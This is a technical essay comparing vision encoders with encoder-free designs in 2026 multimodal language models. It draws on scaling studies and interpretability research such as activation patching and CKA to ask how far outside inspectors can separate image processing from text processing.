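Inkling's image network is listed in the card as a "hierarchical patch encoder", but it is quite different from Gemma 4's 27-layer encoder. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes a few linear layers that merge the pixels of a patch step by step into one vector, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, counts four layers. The network has no attention, so distant parts of a picture can't exchange information until they reach the decoder, the single transformer that also processes the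 text. For inspection purposes, Inkling therefore belongs with the encoder-free models.

The card doesn't give the patch size, but it recommends pictures at least 40 pixels on each side, which suggests the same 40-pixel patches as before. For its benchmark tests, Thinking Machines Lab enlarged smaller pictures to as much as twice their original length and width. At that patch size, a chart of 1,000 by 800 pixels enlarged to 2,000 by 1,600 makes 50 × 40 = 2,000 patches instead of 500. Enlarging adds no detail, but each patch covers less of the chart. The company doesn't explain why it did this, but it would make sense if Inkling had the same weakness with dense pictures as the Gemma 4 12B.

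Sound enters in three steps:

1. The software divides the recording into short chunks and measures how much energy each has in a series of frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them.
2. It rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels.
3. The model looks up a learned vector for each band's level and adds the vectors together to get one input vector for the chunk.

Only the third step uses learned weights. The first two follow a fixed formula, so an inspector can reproduce them and see exactly how coarse the rounding was.

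### Information that moves without attention

Inkling uses both attention and short convolutions to move information between tokens. Raschka notes that every decoder layer contains four of these convolutions, each of which combines a token with the three tokens before it. Two act on the keys and values inside the attention layer. The other two act on the outputs of the attention and expert layers before these outputs join the residual stream.

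Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model can answer a question about a chart when no information passes from the image to the text. In LLaVA, she could block that information by setting the attention weights from text tokens to image tokens to zero in every layer. In Inkling, the convolutions would still carry information from the image tokens to the first three text tokens after the image, and later layers could spread it through the rest of the question by convolution or by attention between text tokens. There, she would also have to block the convolutions at the boundary between image and text.

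Some models that kept an encoder make a related change. *ASTERISM* (2026), a study of whether models use every picture in a prompt, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B uses linear attention in three of every four language-model layers. Ordinary attention computes a weight for each pair of tokens, so an inspector can look up how much a word draws on each image patch. Linear attention instead adds earlier tokens to a running summary of fixed size, which later tokens draw on. Picture and words go into the same summary, and these layers have no list of weights to look up. An inspector can still delete the image tokens and measure what changes, as *ASTERISM* did to isolate single pictures.

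### Kimi, Qwen and Muse Glimmer: three ways to keep an encoder

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model with an encoder called MoonViT-3D. Moonshot mixed text and image tokens in a constant proportion throughout training. It found that including a small share of images from early on tended to work better than adding a large share late, when the total numbers of text and image tokens were the same. Starting early also gave better results in the timing experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, although starting late lowered scores by only about a point.

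*MoonViT V2* reports that Moonshot AI started the 27-layer vision encoder for its next model, Kimi K3, from random weights and trained it jointly with the language model to predict the next token. Earlier encoders in this line had started from SigLIP, a network that Google trained to match pictures with captions. *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and a vision encoder of 401 million.

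K3 is thus a very large version of a design in the first section's table, the one with an encoder that Brown and colleagues trained from scratch. Its vision component had no separate training, but it is easy to take out, and *MoonViT V2* presents it as a network in its own right. Findings about CLIP or SigLIP don't carry over to it, because it never trained on their task or started from their weights. An inspector would have to work out from the beginning what its vectors represent.

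The encoder accounts for about 0.01% of K3's parameters. Removing it would save almost no memory, so one of Google's two arguments for removing encoders barely applies to a model this large.

Qwen3.5's developer also kept a vision encoder but changed the training around it. *ASTERISM* lists early-fusion pre-training and a new vision encoder among the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *ASTERISM* froze the encoder and projector in both models during its own fine-tuning, which shows that outsiders can still isolate the encoder.

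Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* lists a frozen "perception encoder" among the released files. Hugging Face's *muse glimmer* says the encoder has about two billion parameters and that other models use much smaller ones. It is more than twice the size of Meta's encoder for Llama 3, which had 850 million parameters. Around the same time, Google was removing the encoder from one of its models.

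Glimmer's text model and vision encoder are also the easiest of these models' to separate physically. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a set of compressed versions, puts the text model in a 16.8 GB file and the encoder in a 1.4 GB file. The text model runs without the encoder file. But an inspector who wanted to use it as a text-only control would need to know whether Meta trained it on images at any stage. Gemma 4 shows that knowing the encoder was frozen is not enough to determine this.

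### The designs of 2026 side by side

The table is in rough order of date. "Open" means that anyone can download the weights.

| Developer | Model | Date | Vision encoder | When vision enters training | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 (paper) | MoonViT-3D | Constant share throughout | Open | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B | First half of 2026 | Yes | During pre-training | Open | *ASTERISM* |
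| Google | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | First half of 2026 | 150M, frozen in pre-training | During pre-training | Open | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Google | Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 31B | First half of 2026 | 550M, frozen in pre-training | During pre-training | Open | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Thinking Machines Lab | TML-Interaction-Small | May 2026 | None | From the start, all parts together | Not available at announcement | Thinking Machines Lab |
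| Google | Gemma 4 12B | Mid-2026 | None | During pre-training | Open | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | July 2026 | None beyond a four-layer patch network | During pre-training | Open | Raschka |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 (paper) | 401M, trained from scratch with the backbone | Jointly with the language model | Open | *MoonViT V2* |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | About 2B, frozen | Unclear | Open | NVIDIA |

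Published scores don't show which of these designs is best. In Thinking Machines Lab's own comparison, Inkling scored 73.5% on MMMU Pro and Kimi K2.5, which has an encoder and a similar total size, scored 75.0%. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, Inkling led by 78.1% to 77.5%. Raschka advises treating the release's comparisons as a snapshot, because some figures come from other groups' tests and small gaps between different set-ups are hard to interpret. Thinking Machines Lab also used synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 in Inkling's later training, so the two models aren't independent.

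Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports a slightly less favourable comparison. Inkling-Small, the 276-billion-parameter version of Inkling, scored 74.0% on MMMU Pro and 77.4% on CharXiv, while the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 77.3% and 80.8%. Inkling-Small also slightly outscored the full Inkling on MMMU Pro with less than a third of the parameters. If such a large difference in size has so little effect, differences in training data could easily account for the three-point gaps between Inkling-Small and Qwen3.5.

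This evidence doesn't show how well the encoder-free design works in the strongest models. Willison points out that Thinking Machines Lab itself says Inkling isn't the strongest model available and recommends it as a base for customisation. In the company's table, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.2% on MMMU Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, but those scores don't show how either model processes images.

### The closed models

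The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, the current Claude models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Spark. A model's ability to answer questions about a picture doesn't show whether it has an encoder, and other companies' comparisons are little help. Google's June 2026 model ranking lists an architecture type and a parameter count for the leading open models, but dashes for Claude Fable 5. The Inkling-Small card leaves the parameter counts blank for Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna. These gaps suggest that even well-informed competitors had no figure to print, though they don't prove that the developers have published nothing.

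An open model's design doesn't establish the design of a related closed model. Muse Glimmer has a two-billion-parameter vision encoder, and Raschka reports in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, which is available only through Meta's service. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require the two to have the same structure, so Spark might have a different encoder or none. The Gemma 4 models use the same text tokenizer as Gemini 2.5, but that doesn't show how Gemini 4 Argon processes images, especially as Google has built Gemma 4 both with and without an encoder.

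Open weights make outsiders less dependent on a developer's account of a model. Raschka found a limit on how Inkling represents the distance between tokens. The limit is easy to miss in the release post but visible in the configuration file and the code. An inspector could settle most questions about Inkling's structure the same way. But Inkling's model card lists text, images, audio and video as training data without giving their order or proportions, and an inspector couldn't reliably recover either from the finished weights.

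Outsiders can't check the structure or training of a closed model. They can't tell whether a wrong answer about a chart began in a vision encoder, because they can't establish from the model's answers that it has one. They also can't tell whether image tokens have their own experts or share them with text, or whether the developer has kept a copy of the language model from before it was trained on pictures. One of these companies could already be using a well-separated design, but outsiders couldn't confirm it. The developers' own staff can run all these checks, but everyone else has to trust their findings.

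## April 2025 to November 2026: what removing the vision encoder costs

Benchmark scores of released models can't show how much a vision encoder helps, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Four studies give better evidence because each compared its own models, trained on the same data with and without an encoder. Apple's April 2025 study found that the encoder made almost no difference. Three studies from autumn 2026 found that models without an encoder are worse at using pictures, at least at first, but their results differ on whether this gap will close in larger models.

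The vision encoder is the only vision component that an inspector can run and read separately from the rest of the model. Developers are more likely to keep it if models perform better with it.

### Apple: nearly the same loss with or without an encoder

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion parameters. Some had a vision encoder that learned along with the rest of the model, and others passed image patches into the backbone through a single matrix. The usual training mixture was 45% captioned pictures, 45% documents that mix text and pictures, and 10% plain text. Their main measure was the loss on new examples, averaged over these three kinds of data.

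They fitted this loss, L, to a formula that researchers also use for text-only models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A and B are constants. For the encoder-free models, α is 0.301 and β is 0.335. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the second term by 0.81, and doubling the tokens multiplies the third by 0.79. Because these effects are so similar, a developer with more computing power should increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate.

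With the best choice of N and D, the loss is proportional to C^−0.0492 without an encoder and C^−0.0494 with one, where C is the training computation. Either way, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

For a given budget, the best encoder-free model was trained on more tokens and had fewer parameters than the best model with an encoder, so it needs less compute to run. Encoder-free models also trained faster and used less memory.

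Understandably, people took this as the end of the encoder's advantage. Many earlier comparisons had given the encoder a head start by using a pretrained one. Here neither design had a head start, and the similar slopes gave no sign that the encoder would pull ahead with more computation. After fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder-free model averaged 47.6 on five sets of questions about pictures, compared with 46.8 for the version with an encoder.

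Starting with a pretrained vision encoder helped in one of Apple's experiments, which compared a model using OpenAI's CLIP encoder with an encoder-free model. Both were built from pretrained parts. The encoder-free model could catch up on text and on documents that mix text and images by training longer, but the gap on captions was harder to close.

### Lifetime compute

A pretrained encoder has already learned from pictures, has weights that only image tokens use, and processes the picture before the words can interact with it. Brown and colleagues tested these advantages separately, training every part of every model themselves.

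They compared designs at equal lifetime compute, which is the total training computation of all the stages that produce the final model:

lifetime compute = encoder pretraining + text-only training + multimodal training

Most comparisons count only the last stage. That favours pretrained encoders, whose earlier training can be enormous. Google trained SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, on 40 billion image-text pairs. At 256 tokens per picture, that is about 10 trillion image tokens. (The final fine-tuning on questions about pictures doesn't count towards lifetime compute, because every model gets the same amount.)

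When total compute is fixed, a model that uses more compute per step trains for fewer steps. With 2.34 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations, a 1.7-billion-parameter text-only model trains for 47,700 steps, while a model with the same backbone and an encoder trains for 45,300.

Their main measure is the average score on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Some of the questions can be answered without seeing the pictures. A text-only model scored 28 when blank images replaced the pictures in both fine-tuning and testing, so the scores below are best compared with 28 rather than zero.

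### Pretraining the encoder made little difference

A model with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and an encoder that started from random weights scored 49.0 after 1.04 × 10²² FLOPs of training. Four models whose encoders were each pretrained in a different way scored between 47.2 and 49.3. Freezing one of these encoders during multimodal training lowered its model's score from 47.5 to 45.5.

With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the encoder trained from scratch led by at least three points. Part of that lead probably comes from how the comparison counted the budget, since encoder pretraining used more than a quarter of it.

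How encoder pretraining is counted can't explain everything. Brown and colleagues also gave several models the same multimodal training and left encoder pretraining out of the count. More pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a test of object recognition, from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model's score on picture questions fell from 43.2 to 41.6. A model with an encoder trained from scratch scored 43.5.

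These encoders were pretrained on the same images that the models later used, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from released encoders such as SigLIP 2, which learned from other data.

### Vision-only weights did matter

The next comparison tested the effect of removing the encoder. The models have the same 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and the same lifetime compute, 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. All except the plain encoder-free model have an extra 0.4 billion parameters somewhere.

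| Design | Picture questions, average | Charts and text in images | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| Encoder-free | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Encoder-free, wider backbone | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Encoder-free, deeper backbone | 38.7 | 26.3 | 51.2 |
| Vision-only modules in layers 1–8 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Vision-only modules in the last eight layers | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |
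| Extra modules in layers 1–8, used by all tokens | 42.3 | 30.8 | 51.2 |

The encoder-free model scored 11.0 points above the blank-image score of 28 when given the images, and the model with an encoder scored 16.4 points above it. Removing the encoder therefore reduced the gain from images by about a third. The loss was largest on charts and text in images, and text scores didn't fall.

Giving the backbone as many extra parameters as the encoder has didn't improve its results on images. This comparison slightly disadvantages the larger backbones, which trained on fewer tokens to stay within the compute budget. In a separate test with equal numbers of tokens, a wider backbone matched the encoder, but it needed 0.8 billion extra parameters, twice the encoder's size, and about a third more computation.

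The vision-only modules sit inside the backbone. In each of the first eight layers, the feed-forward step becomes

new value = x + F(x) + m × V(x)

where F is the shared feed-forward network, V is the vision-only one, and m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. (The layer normalises x before it goes into F and V.) If x is 3, F(x) is 2 and V(x) is 1, a text token ends up with 5 and an image token with 6. These modules did as well as an encoder. When text tokens could use them too, about half of the improvement on charts and text in images disappeared.

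The encoder's advantage in these experiments came from extra weights early in the processing, especially weights used only for images. A model can have such weights without a separate network in front of the backbone.

Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with five backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, encoder-free models needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as much computation to match models with an encoder on questions about images. Models with early vision-only modules (here including some in the attention layers) needed 1.0 to 1.1 times as much.

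They also tried richer input stages like those of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling. With 224-by-224-pixel images, the Gemma-style stage scored 40.5 and the Inkling-style stage 35.9, both well below the encoder's 44.4. In a longer run, the Inkling-style stage matched the encoder's score of 40.2 when it compressed 640-by-640-pixel images into the same 256 tokens. But the encoder was still getting 224-by-224-pixel images, which have about an eighth as many pixels. Higher resolution can evidently make up for some missing vision capacity, which fits with Gemma 4 12B's steep losses when Google reduced the number of image tokens.

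### Adding vision to a finished language model

An inspector would like a copy of the language model from before it learned from pictures. Brown and colleagues tested what that order of training costs by taking a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had trained on a trillion tokens of text and then adding vision in different ways:

| Design | Picture questions, vision added late | Picture questions, vision from the start | Text benchmarks, vision added late |
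|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 48.6 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| Early vision-only modules | 50.1 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Encoder-free | 39.8 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| Pretrained encoder | 43.5 | not reported | 56.5 |
| Text-only control | – | – | 57.3 |

Adding pictures late made almost no difference when the model had vision-only weights in either place, but it lowered the score by 5.6 points when the model had none. A developer who keeps an encoder can therefore save a text-only copy of the model for comparison and lose very little performance, while a developer of an encoder-free model would lose much more.

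Another experiment in the same study had a less encouraging result. Delaying the image data until a quarter of the way through training, with the total amount fixed, lowered the score of a model with an encoder from 42.5 to 35.0. That model trained on only about 20 billion tokens of image-text data, while the models in the table trained on nearly 100 billion after their text training. The difference suggests that a new encoder needs a lot of image data to catch up.

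### Why Apple got a different answer

Brown and colleagues suggest two main reasons why Shukor and colleagues found no advantage for the encoder. The first is the encoder's learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Apple trained its encoders at a small fraction of the backbone's rate. When Brown and colleagues did the same with a 1-billion-parameter backbone, the encoder's lead nearly vanished:

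| Encoder's learning rate, relative to the backbone | Caption loss (lower is better) | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.096 | 36.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.211 | 32.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.230 | 31.2 |
| No encoder | 1.243 | 31.0 |

The second is the averaged loss. If an encoder lowers the loss on captions by 0.15 but leaves the losses on mixed documents and plain text unchanged, the average of the three falls by only 0.05, which is easy to miss. In one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, the averaged losses were equal even though the model with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on picture questions.

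The type of caption also mattered. Apple used captions from the web, where the text attached to a picture often describes it poorly. Brown and colleagues had a model write new ones. When Brown's group combined web captions with the low learning rate, the encoder-free models had lower caption loss than the models with encoders, as in Apple's study.

These experiments show that Apple's choices are enough to erase the encoder's lead in Brown and colleagues' models. Brown and colleagues did not rerun Apple's models, so they can't establish that the same choices produced Apple's result, and they write only that it "may reflect" them.

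Each explanation also has some evidence against it. In Apple's own tests, lowering the encoder's rate from 0.1 to 0.01 of the backbone's improved the loss slightly and raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 34.84% to 38.77%. In the table above, the same change made results worse. Apple lists no run at the full rate for an encoder trained from scratch, so we can't tell whether it would have helped. The two groups also used different optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights), and this difference could affect which rate works best.

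The averaged loss can't explain why Apple's encoder-free model was still 0.8 points ahead after fine-tuning, because that lead was measured on answers to questions about pictures. An undertrained encoder could explain the lead, so the learning rate is the more important of the two conjectures. Rerunning a few of Apple's models at the full learning rate would test that conjecture.

For now, Brown and colleagues have the stronger evidence about visual ability because they measured it on 16 benchmarks at many sizes and budgets. Apple's finding is mainly about a loss, only part of which comes from pictures.

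### Does the gap close with scale?

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, a 2026 study from Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chen, Ni and colleagues predict that models without an encoder will catch up with those that have one. They trained mixture-of-experts models of 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion total parameters, with at most 2.4 billion active for each token. The models with an encoder start from the released SigLIP 2, whose pretraining doesn't count towards their budget.

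On text, the two designs needed almost the same computation. On image-text data, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss at the largest budget tested (an efficiency of 0.62). Their best backbone was also larger, requiring about 1.25 times as much computation per token. Apple had found that encoder-free models need fewer parameters, but its encoders started from random weights, so its backbones didn't receive features from a pretrained encoder.

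Developers often train a model on more tokens than is optimal for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. When Chen and colleagues trained on five times the optimal number of tokens, the encoder-free models needed 1.9 times as much computation to match the models with encoders.

The prediction comes from the slopes. For each design, they fitted the lowest loss achievable with computation C to

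L = E + K × C^−γ

The encoder-free models start with a higher loss but have a larger γ, so their loss falls faster. If both curves continue and have the same E, they cross at about 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². Training on five times the optimal number of tokens moves the crossing to 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Chen and colleagues estimate that Moonshot AI used about 10²⁵ FLOPs to pretrain Kimi K2.5, roughly a thousand times more.

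A crossing point like this is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the reducible part of the loss, K × C^−γ, is 20% higher for the encoder-free design than for the design with an encoder at some starting budget. If the two values of γ differ by 0.02, the curves cross after compute has grown by a factor of 1.2^(1/0.02), or about 9,100. If they differ by 0.03, the factor is about 440. The published interval accounts for noise in the fits, but not for curves that bend or a different E for each design. If E is higher without an encoder, the curves may never cross.

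The results from Brown and colleagues' largest models are probably consistent with the prediction. With 3.12 × 10²² FLOPs, a 6.4-billion-parameter backbone scored 54.6 with an encoder and 49.1 without. Chen and colleagues count only the computation spent on image-text data, which was about 30% of that total, or 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That amount is below the later of their two crossing points, which is probably the fairer comparison for a model trained on so many tokens for its size.

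The trend in Brown and colleagues' results is unclear too. Their fitted equations put the encoder's lead on picture questions at

2.9 + 0.50 × ln D

where D is the training budget, expressed in billions of text tokens. The lead grows from 5.2 points at 100 billion to 6.2 at 700 billion. In a separate series with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, however, it shrank from 6.8 points at the smallest budget to 2.8 at the largest.

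How quickly the gap closes also depends on the type of picture. Chen and colleagues found that encoder-free models had almost caught up on science and mathematics figures at the largest budget and were closing in quickly on charts. By the same extrapolation, the models would take much longer to catch up on screenshots, scanned text and captions. The researchers suggest this is because a model can reduce a chart to a few symbols and then rely on language, whereas reading a scanned page requires fine visual detail throughout.

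### How much of the loss comes from the picture?

A model can get better at predicting the text in image-text data without looking at the images, because captions and answers follow patterns of their own. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, a study from Rice University published in November, separate the two. They score the same text three times, with the real image, with the image cut into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffled, and with a plain grey image of the same size. The visual information gain is

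gain = loss with the grey image − loss with the real image

The shuffled image divides this gain into two parts. The improvement from grey to shuffled comes from global information, such as colours and textures. The rest, from shuffled to real, comes from layout information, which depends on how the patches are arranged and is needed for most reading.

For a 323-million-parameter backbone tested on scanned documents, the gain was 0.82 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm) with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and 0.10 without one. Layout accounted for 0.70 nats of the gain with the encoder and 0.06 without it. With the encoder, having the patches in the right order roughly doubled the probability the model gave to the correct next token, on a geometric average. Without the encoder, the right order raised that probability by about 6%.

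The encoder-free model's loss on these documents fell by 0.83 nats over training, but the picture never accounted for more than 0.11 nats of its performance. Nearly all the improvement was in language. This is a problem for any study that compares designs by loss alone, as Shukor and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do.

A more direct test is consistent with these measurements. On digits that the model had to read from a document, the picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it.

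Ge and colleagues conclude that the encoder's pretraining supplies this ability early in training. When they replaced SigLIP 2 with a randomly initialized copy, the model did no better on scanned documents after 8 billion tokens than a model with no encoder. Brown and colleagues found that pretraining doesn't matter, but their shortest main runs used a budget equivalent to 56 billion tokens. Both results make sense if pretraining gives the encoder an early advantage that disappears with enough training.

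The small encoder-free models in this study, none with more than about a billion parameters, had between 0.04 and 0.07 nats of layout information on scanned documents. In released encoder-free models (Gemma 4 12B and two research families, NEO and Mono-InternVL), Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with an encoder. Gemma 4 12B has therefore learned to use page layout without an encoder.

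We can't tell from this how much extra training it needed, because the released models also differ in data and size. Not all three families show that fully shared weights are enough, either. Mono-InternVL has no encoder, but its backbone has separate weights for images, much like the vision-only modules that worked for Brown and colleagues.

The method doesn't require a separate component, so an inspector could use it on an encoder-free model. She could give the model the bar chart, then a grey image, then the shuffled chart, and compare the probabilities of the correct growth figure. The grey image keeps the image tokens in place, which avoids one problem with deleting the picture from the prompt. Plain grey images are unusual in training data, which could have caused another problem, but substituting an unrelated document gave similar results. The comparison would show how much the answer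 depends on the chart, but not which weights process it.

### The price of a separate vision component

At the scales tested, vision-only weights saved a lot of computation and had almost no effect on text scores. Brown and colleagues found that a model with a 4-billion-parameter backbone took 3% longer to train with an encoder than without one. The slowdown is more noticeable in use, because the backbone can't start until the encoder has finished processing the picture, which delays the first word of the answer.

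Early vision-only modules avoid most of that delay and score about as well, so a developer has a performance reason to prefer them to an encoder. An inspector would prefer the encoder, because the modules leave no single point where she could stop a detail of the chart from reaching the text. She can still read the image vectors after the eighth layer, but text tokens can take in information from the image before then.

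At least one company, Thinking Machines Lab, has gone back to using a vision encoder. Its Inkling model had no encoder, but the successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters, according to Brown and colleagues.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest backbone that Brown and colleagues trained has 6.4 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' largest has 44 billion, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The benchmarks are mostly short questions about still images. Brown and colleagues leave video and documents with several images to later work, and they did their multimodal training on 224-pixel images, which are too small for most documents.

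They also didn't test mixture-of-experts backbones, which most of the largest open models use. Shukor and colleagues found that experts in their encoder-free models specialised by modality, most strongly in the first and last layers, and that this learned division worked better than a fixed one. Chen and colleagues found that removing the encoder concentrated image tokens on fewer experts. If the router can reserve enough experts for images by itself, adding an encoder or fixed modules to a very large model may improve it less than these results suggest.

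## 2024 to 2026: what researchers found inside each design

How far a model's backbone keeps image and text information apart depends on what it learned in training, which an architecture diagram can't show. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside several of these designs, and some of the results would have been hard to predict. Chameleon has almost no vision-only weights, but much of the image information it uses for text arrives through a single token. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, but it processes images almost independently of the text for its first twelve layers.

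### Activation patching and CKA

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with those from another, to test how they affect the output. Suppose one chart shows growth of 20% and another shows 50%. An inspector runs the model on both, then reruns it on the first chart, but at layer 10 she copies in the second chart's activations at the image positions. If the answer changes to 50%, later layers were still using the growth figure from those positions. If it stays at 20%, the figure had probably already reached the text positions. A related method, attention knockout, stops chosen tokens from attending to others and measures what the model can no longer do.

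Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score for two sets of activations computed from the same inputs. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. In its simplest form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the inputs form the same pattern in both tables and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. With one number per input, the activations −1, 0 and 1 have a CKA of 1 with −10, 0 and 10, and a CKA of 0 with 1, −2 and 1. Rotating or rescaling a table makes no difference, so CKA can compare networks that store the same facts in different directions.

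Two sets of vectors can differ substantially and still have a high CKA. CKA subtracts the average, which removes anything that every input has in common, so if a prompt shifted every picture's vector by the same amount, the score would stay at exactly 1. The largest variations also dominate the score. If the text added an unrelated signal half as large as the image signal, in a separate direction, CKA would fall only to about 0.97. An intervention such as patching is therefore better evidence of separation than a similarity score.

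### Where text and image vectors overlap in models with an encoder

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. They sorted each model's activations on captioned pictures into 8,192 neighbourhoods, each with a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. They called a neighbourhood mixed if neither text nor images made up at least 80% of its members. The number of mixed neighbourhoods changed with depth:

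| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

Qwen3-VL feeds features from several depths of its encoder into several early layers of the backbone, which probably explains its early peak. This design also gives an inspector several interfaces to read instead of one. In both models, even the highest count is less than 6% of all neighbourhoods.

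As with the clusters that Liang and colleagues found, this doesn't mean that the other 94% keep text and image information apart. Kachko and colleagues also tested whether the model could use a concept from one modality at the other's positions. They moved activations part of the way towards the centre of a neighbourhood:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × centre

They then scored the output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the neighbourhood's concept in fluent language. At layer 8 of LLaVA, where no neighbourhood mixed text and image activations, moving image activations towards the centres of text neighbourhoods scored 1.24. Moving them towards the centres of image neighbourhoods scored only slightly higher, at 1.31. Moving text activations towards image neighbourhoods scored 0.92.

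The two kinds of vector therefore occupy different regions, but later layers can respond to a text concept placed at an image position. Another model assigned the scores, and each concept's score is its best across 15 values of α. The scores show what LLaVA can respond to, which may differ from what it does without intervention.

### When the picture's information reaches the text

*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) reports that masking the image tokens in the early layers of seven multimodal models lowered accuracy sharply, while masking them beyond layers 18 to 20 made little difference. By then the text positions already held the image information needed for the answer. An inspector who wants to stop a picture from influencing the answer has to intervene well before those layers.

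Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, found a similar turning point with a different method. At each layer of two LLaVA models, they averaged the vectors at the image positions and, separately, at the question positions. They then estimated how much each average revealed about the answer, dividing the total into four parts:

total = redundant + vision-unique + language-unique + synergy

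Redundant information is available from either average, unique information from only one, and synergy only from both together. For example, seeing only one of two coins gives no information about whether they match.

In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, about 82% of the information was language-unique and about 6% was vision-unique. The method labels information by its position, not its origin, so the low vision-unique share doesn't mean the model mostly ignored the picture. In the first section's worked example, 1.0 of the text token's 1.8 came from the picture, and the method would count that 1.0 as language. Wu and colleagues interpret the result as translation, in which visual evidence moves into the question tokens early and the model reasons from there. The language-unique share starts to rise steeply at around layer 19, in line with the masking results.

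The number of bits can't be literal, because the total averages about 22 bits, enough to pick one answer out of four million, and these questions have far fewer possible answers. Wu and colleagues describe their estimates as a proxy, so the changes between layers are more trustworthy than the amounts. They put synergy below 2% in their summary, but the averages they report for the last layer give 1.28 out of 22.28 bits, or nearly 6%.

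In a causal test, they stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, but all three rose in just two of the six tasks. In a task that involves comparing objects' attributes, vision-unique information fell by 86%.

### Perception errors and reasoning errors

The first section described an inspector who wants to know whether a model misread a chart or read it correctly and then miscalculated. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), a different group from LLaVA's developers, ran a similar test in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. They studied the value vectors at image positions in the language model. They placed the image before the question so that the question couldn't affect these vectors.

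In LLaVA-OneVision, the best of these values beat the encoder's projected output on all six tests of perception. They scored 64.8 on locating an object from a description, compared with 59.6 for the encoder's output. The ability to outline objects improved until layers 14 and 15, then dropped steeply. Perception therefore continues past the encoder, and an inspector who reads only the interface would miss some of it.

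Liu and colleagues then used the image values to answer questions directly, by choosing the picture or point whose values were most similar to those in the question. They counted how often this gave the right answer when the model's own answer was wrong. Their figures imply the following:

| Task | Model's answers that were wrong | Wrong answers where the image values were right | Expected from guessing |
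|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture is most similar | 20.7% | 89% | 50% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 46.2% | 72% | 50% |
| Matching points on two objects | 64.0% | 12% | 25% |

For visual similarity, the model nearly always had the right information when it answered wrongly, so most of these errors arose after perception. Guessing alone would have produced about two thirds of the art-style result, which attracts more attention because it amounts to a third of all the questions. For matching points, on the questions the model got wrong, comparing the image values gave the right answer less often than guessing would, so most of those errors are probably failures of perception, unless the similarity test was too crude to find the information.

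This works because the tasks only require comparing pictures. Working out a growth figure also requires finding two bars and doing arithmetic, so the inspector would need a classifier for the bar heights and still couldn't be sure the backbone had linked them to the right years. She would also have to put the picture before any text, because earlier text can change the image values. When Liu and colleagues put a correct description of the scene before the picture, the image values' score for labelling the parts of night-time motorway scenes rose from 63.4 to 68.2, while a wrong description lowered it to 62.1.

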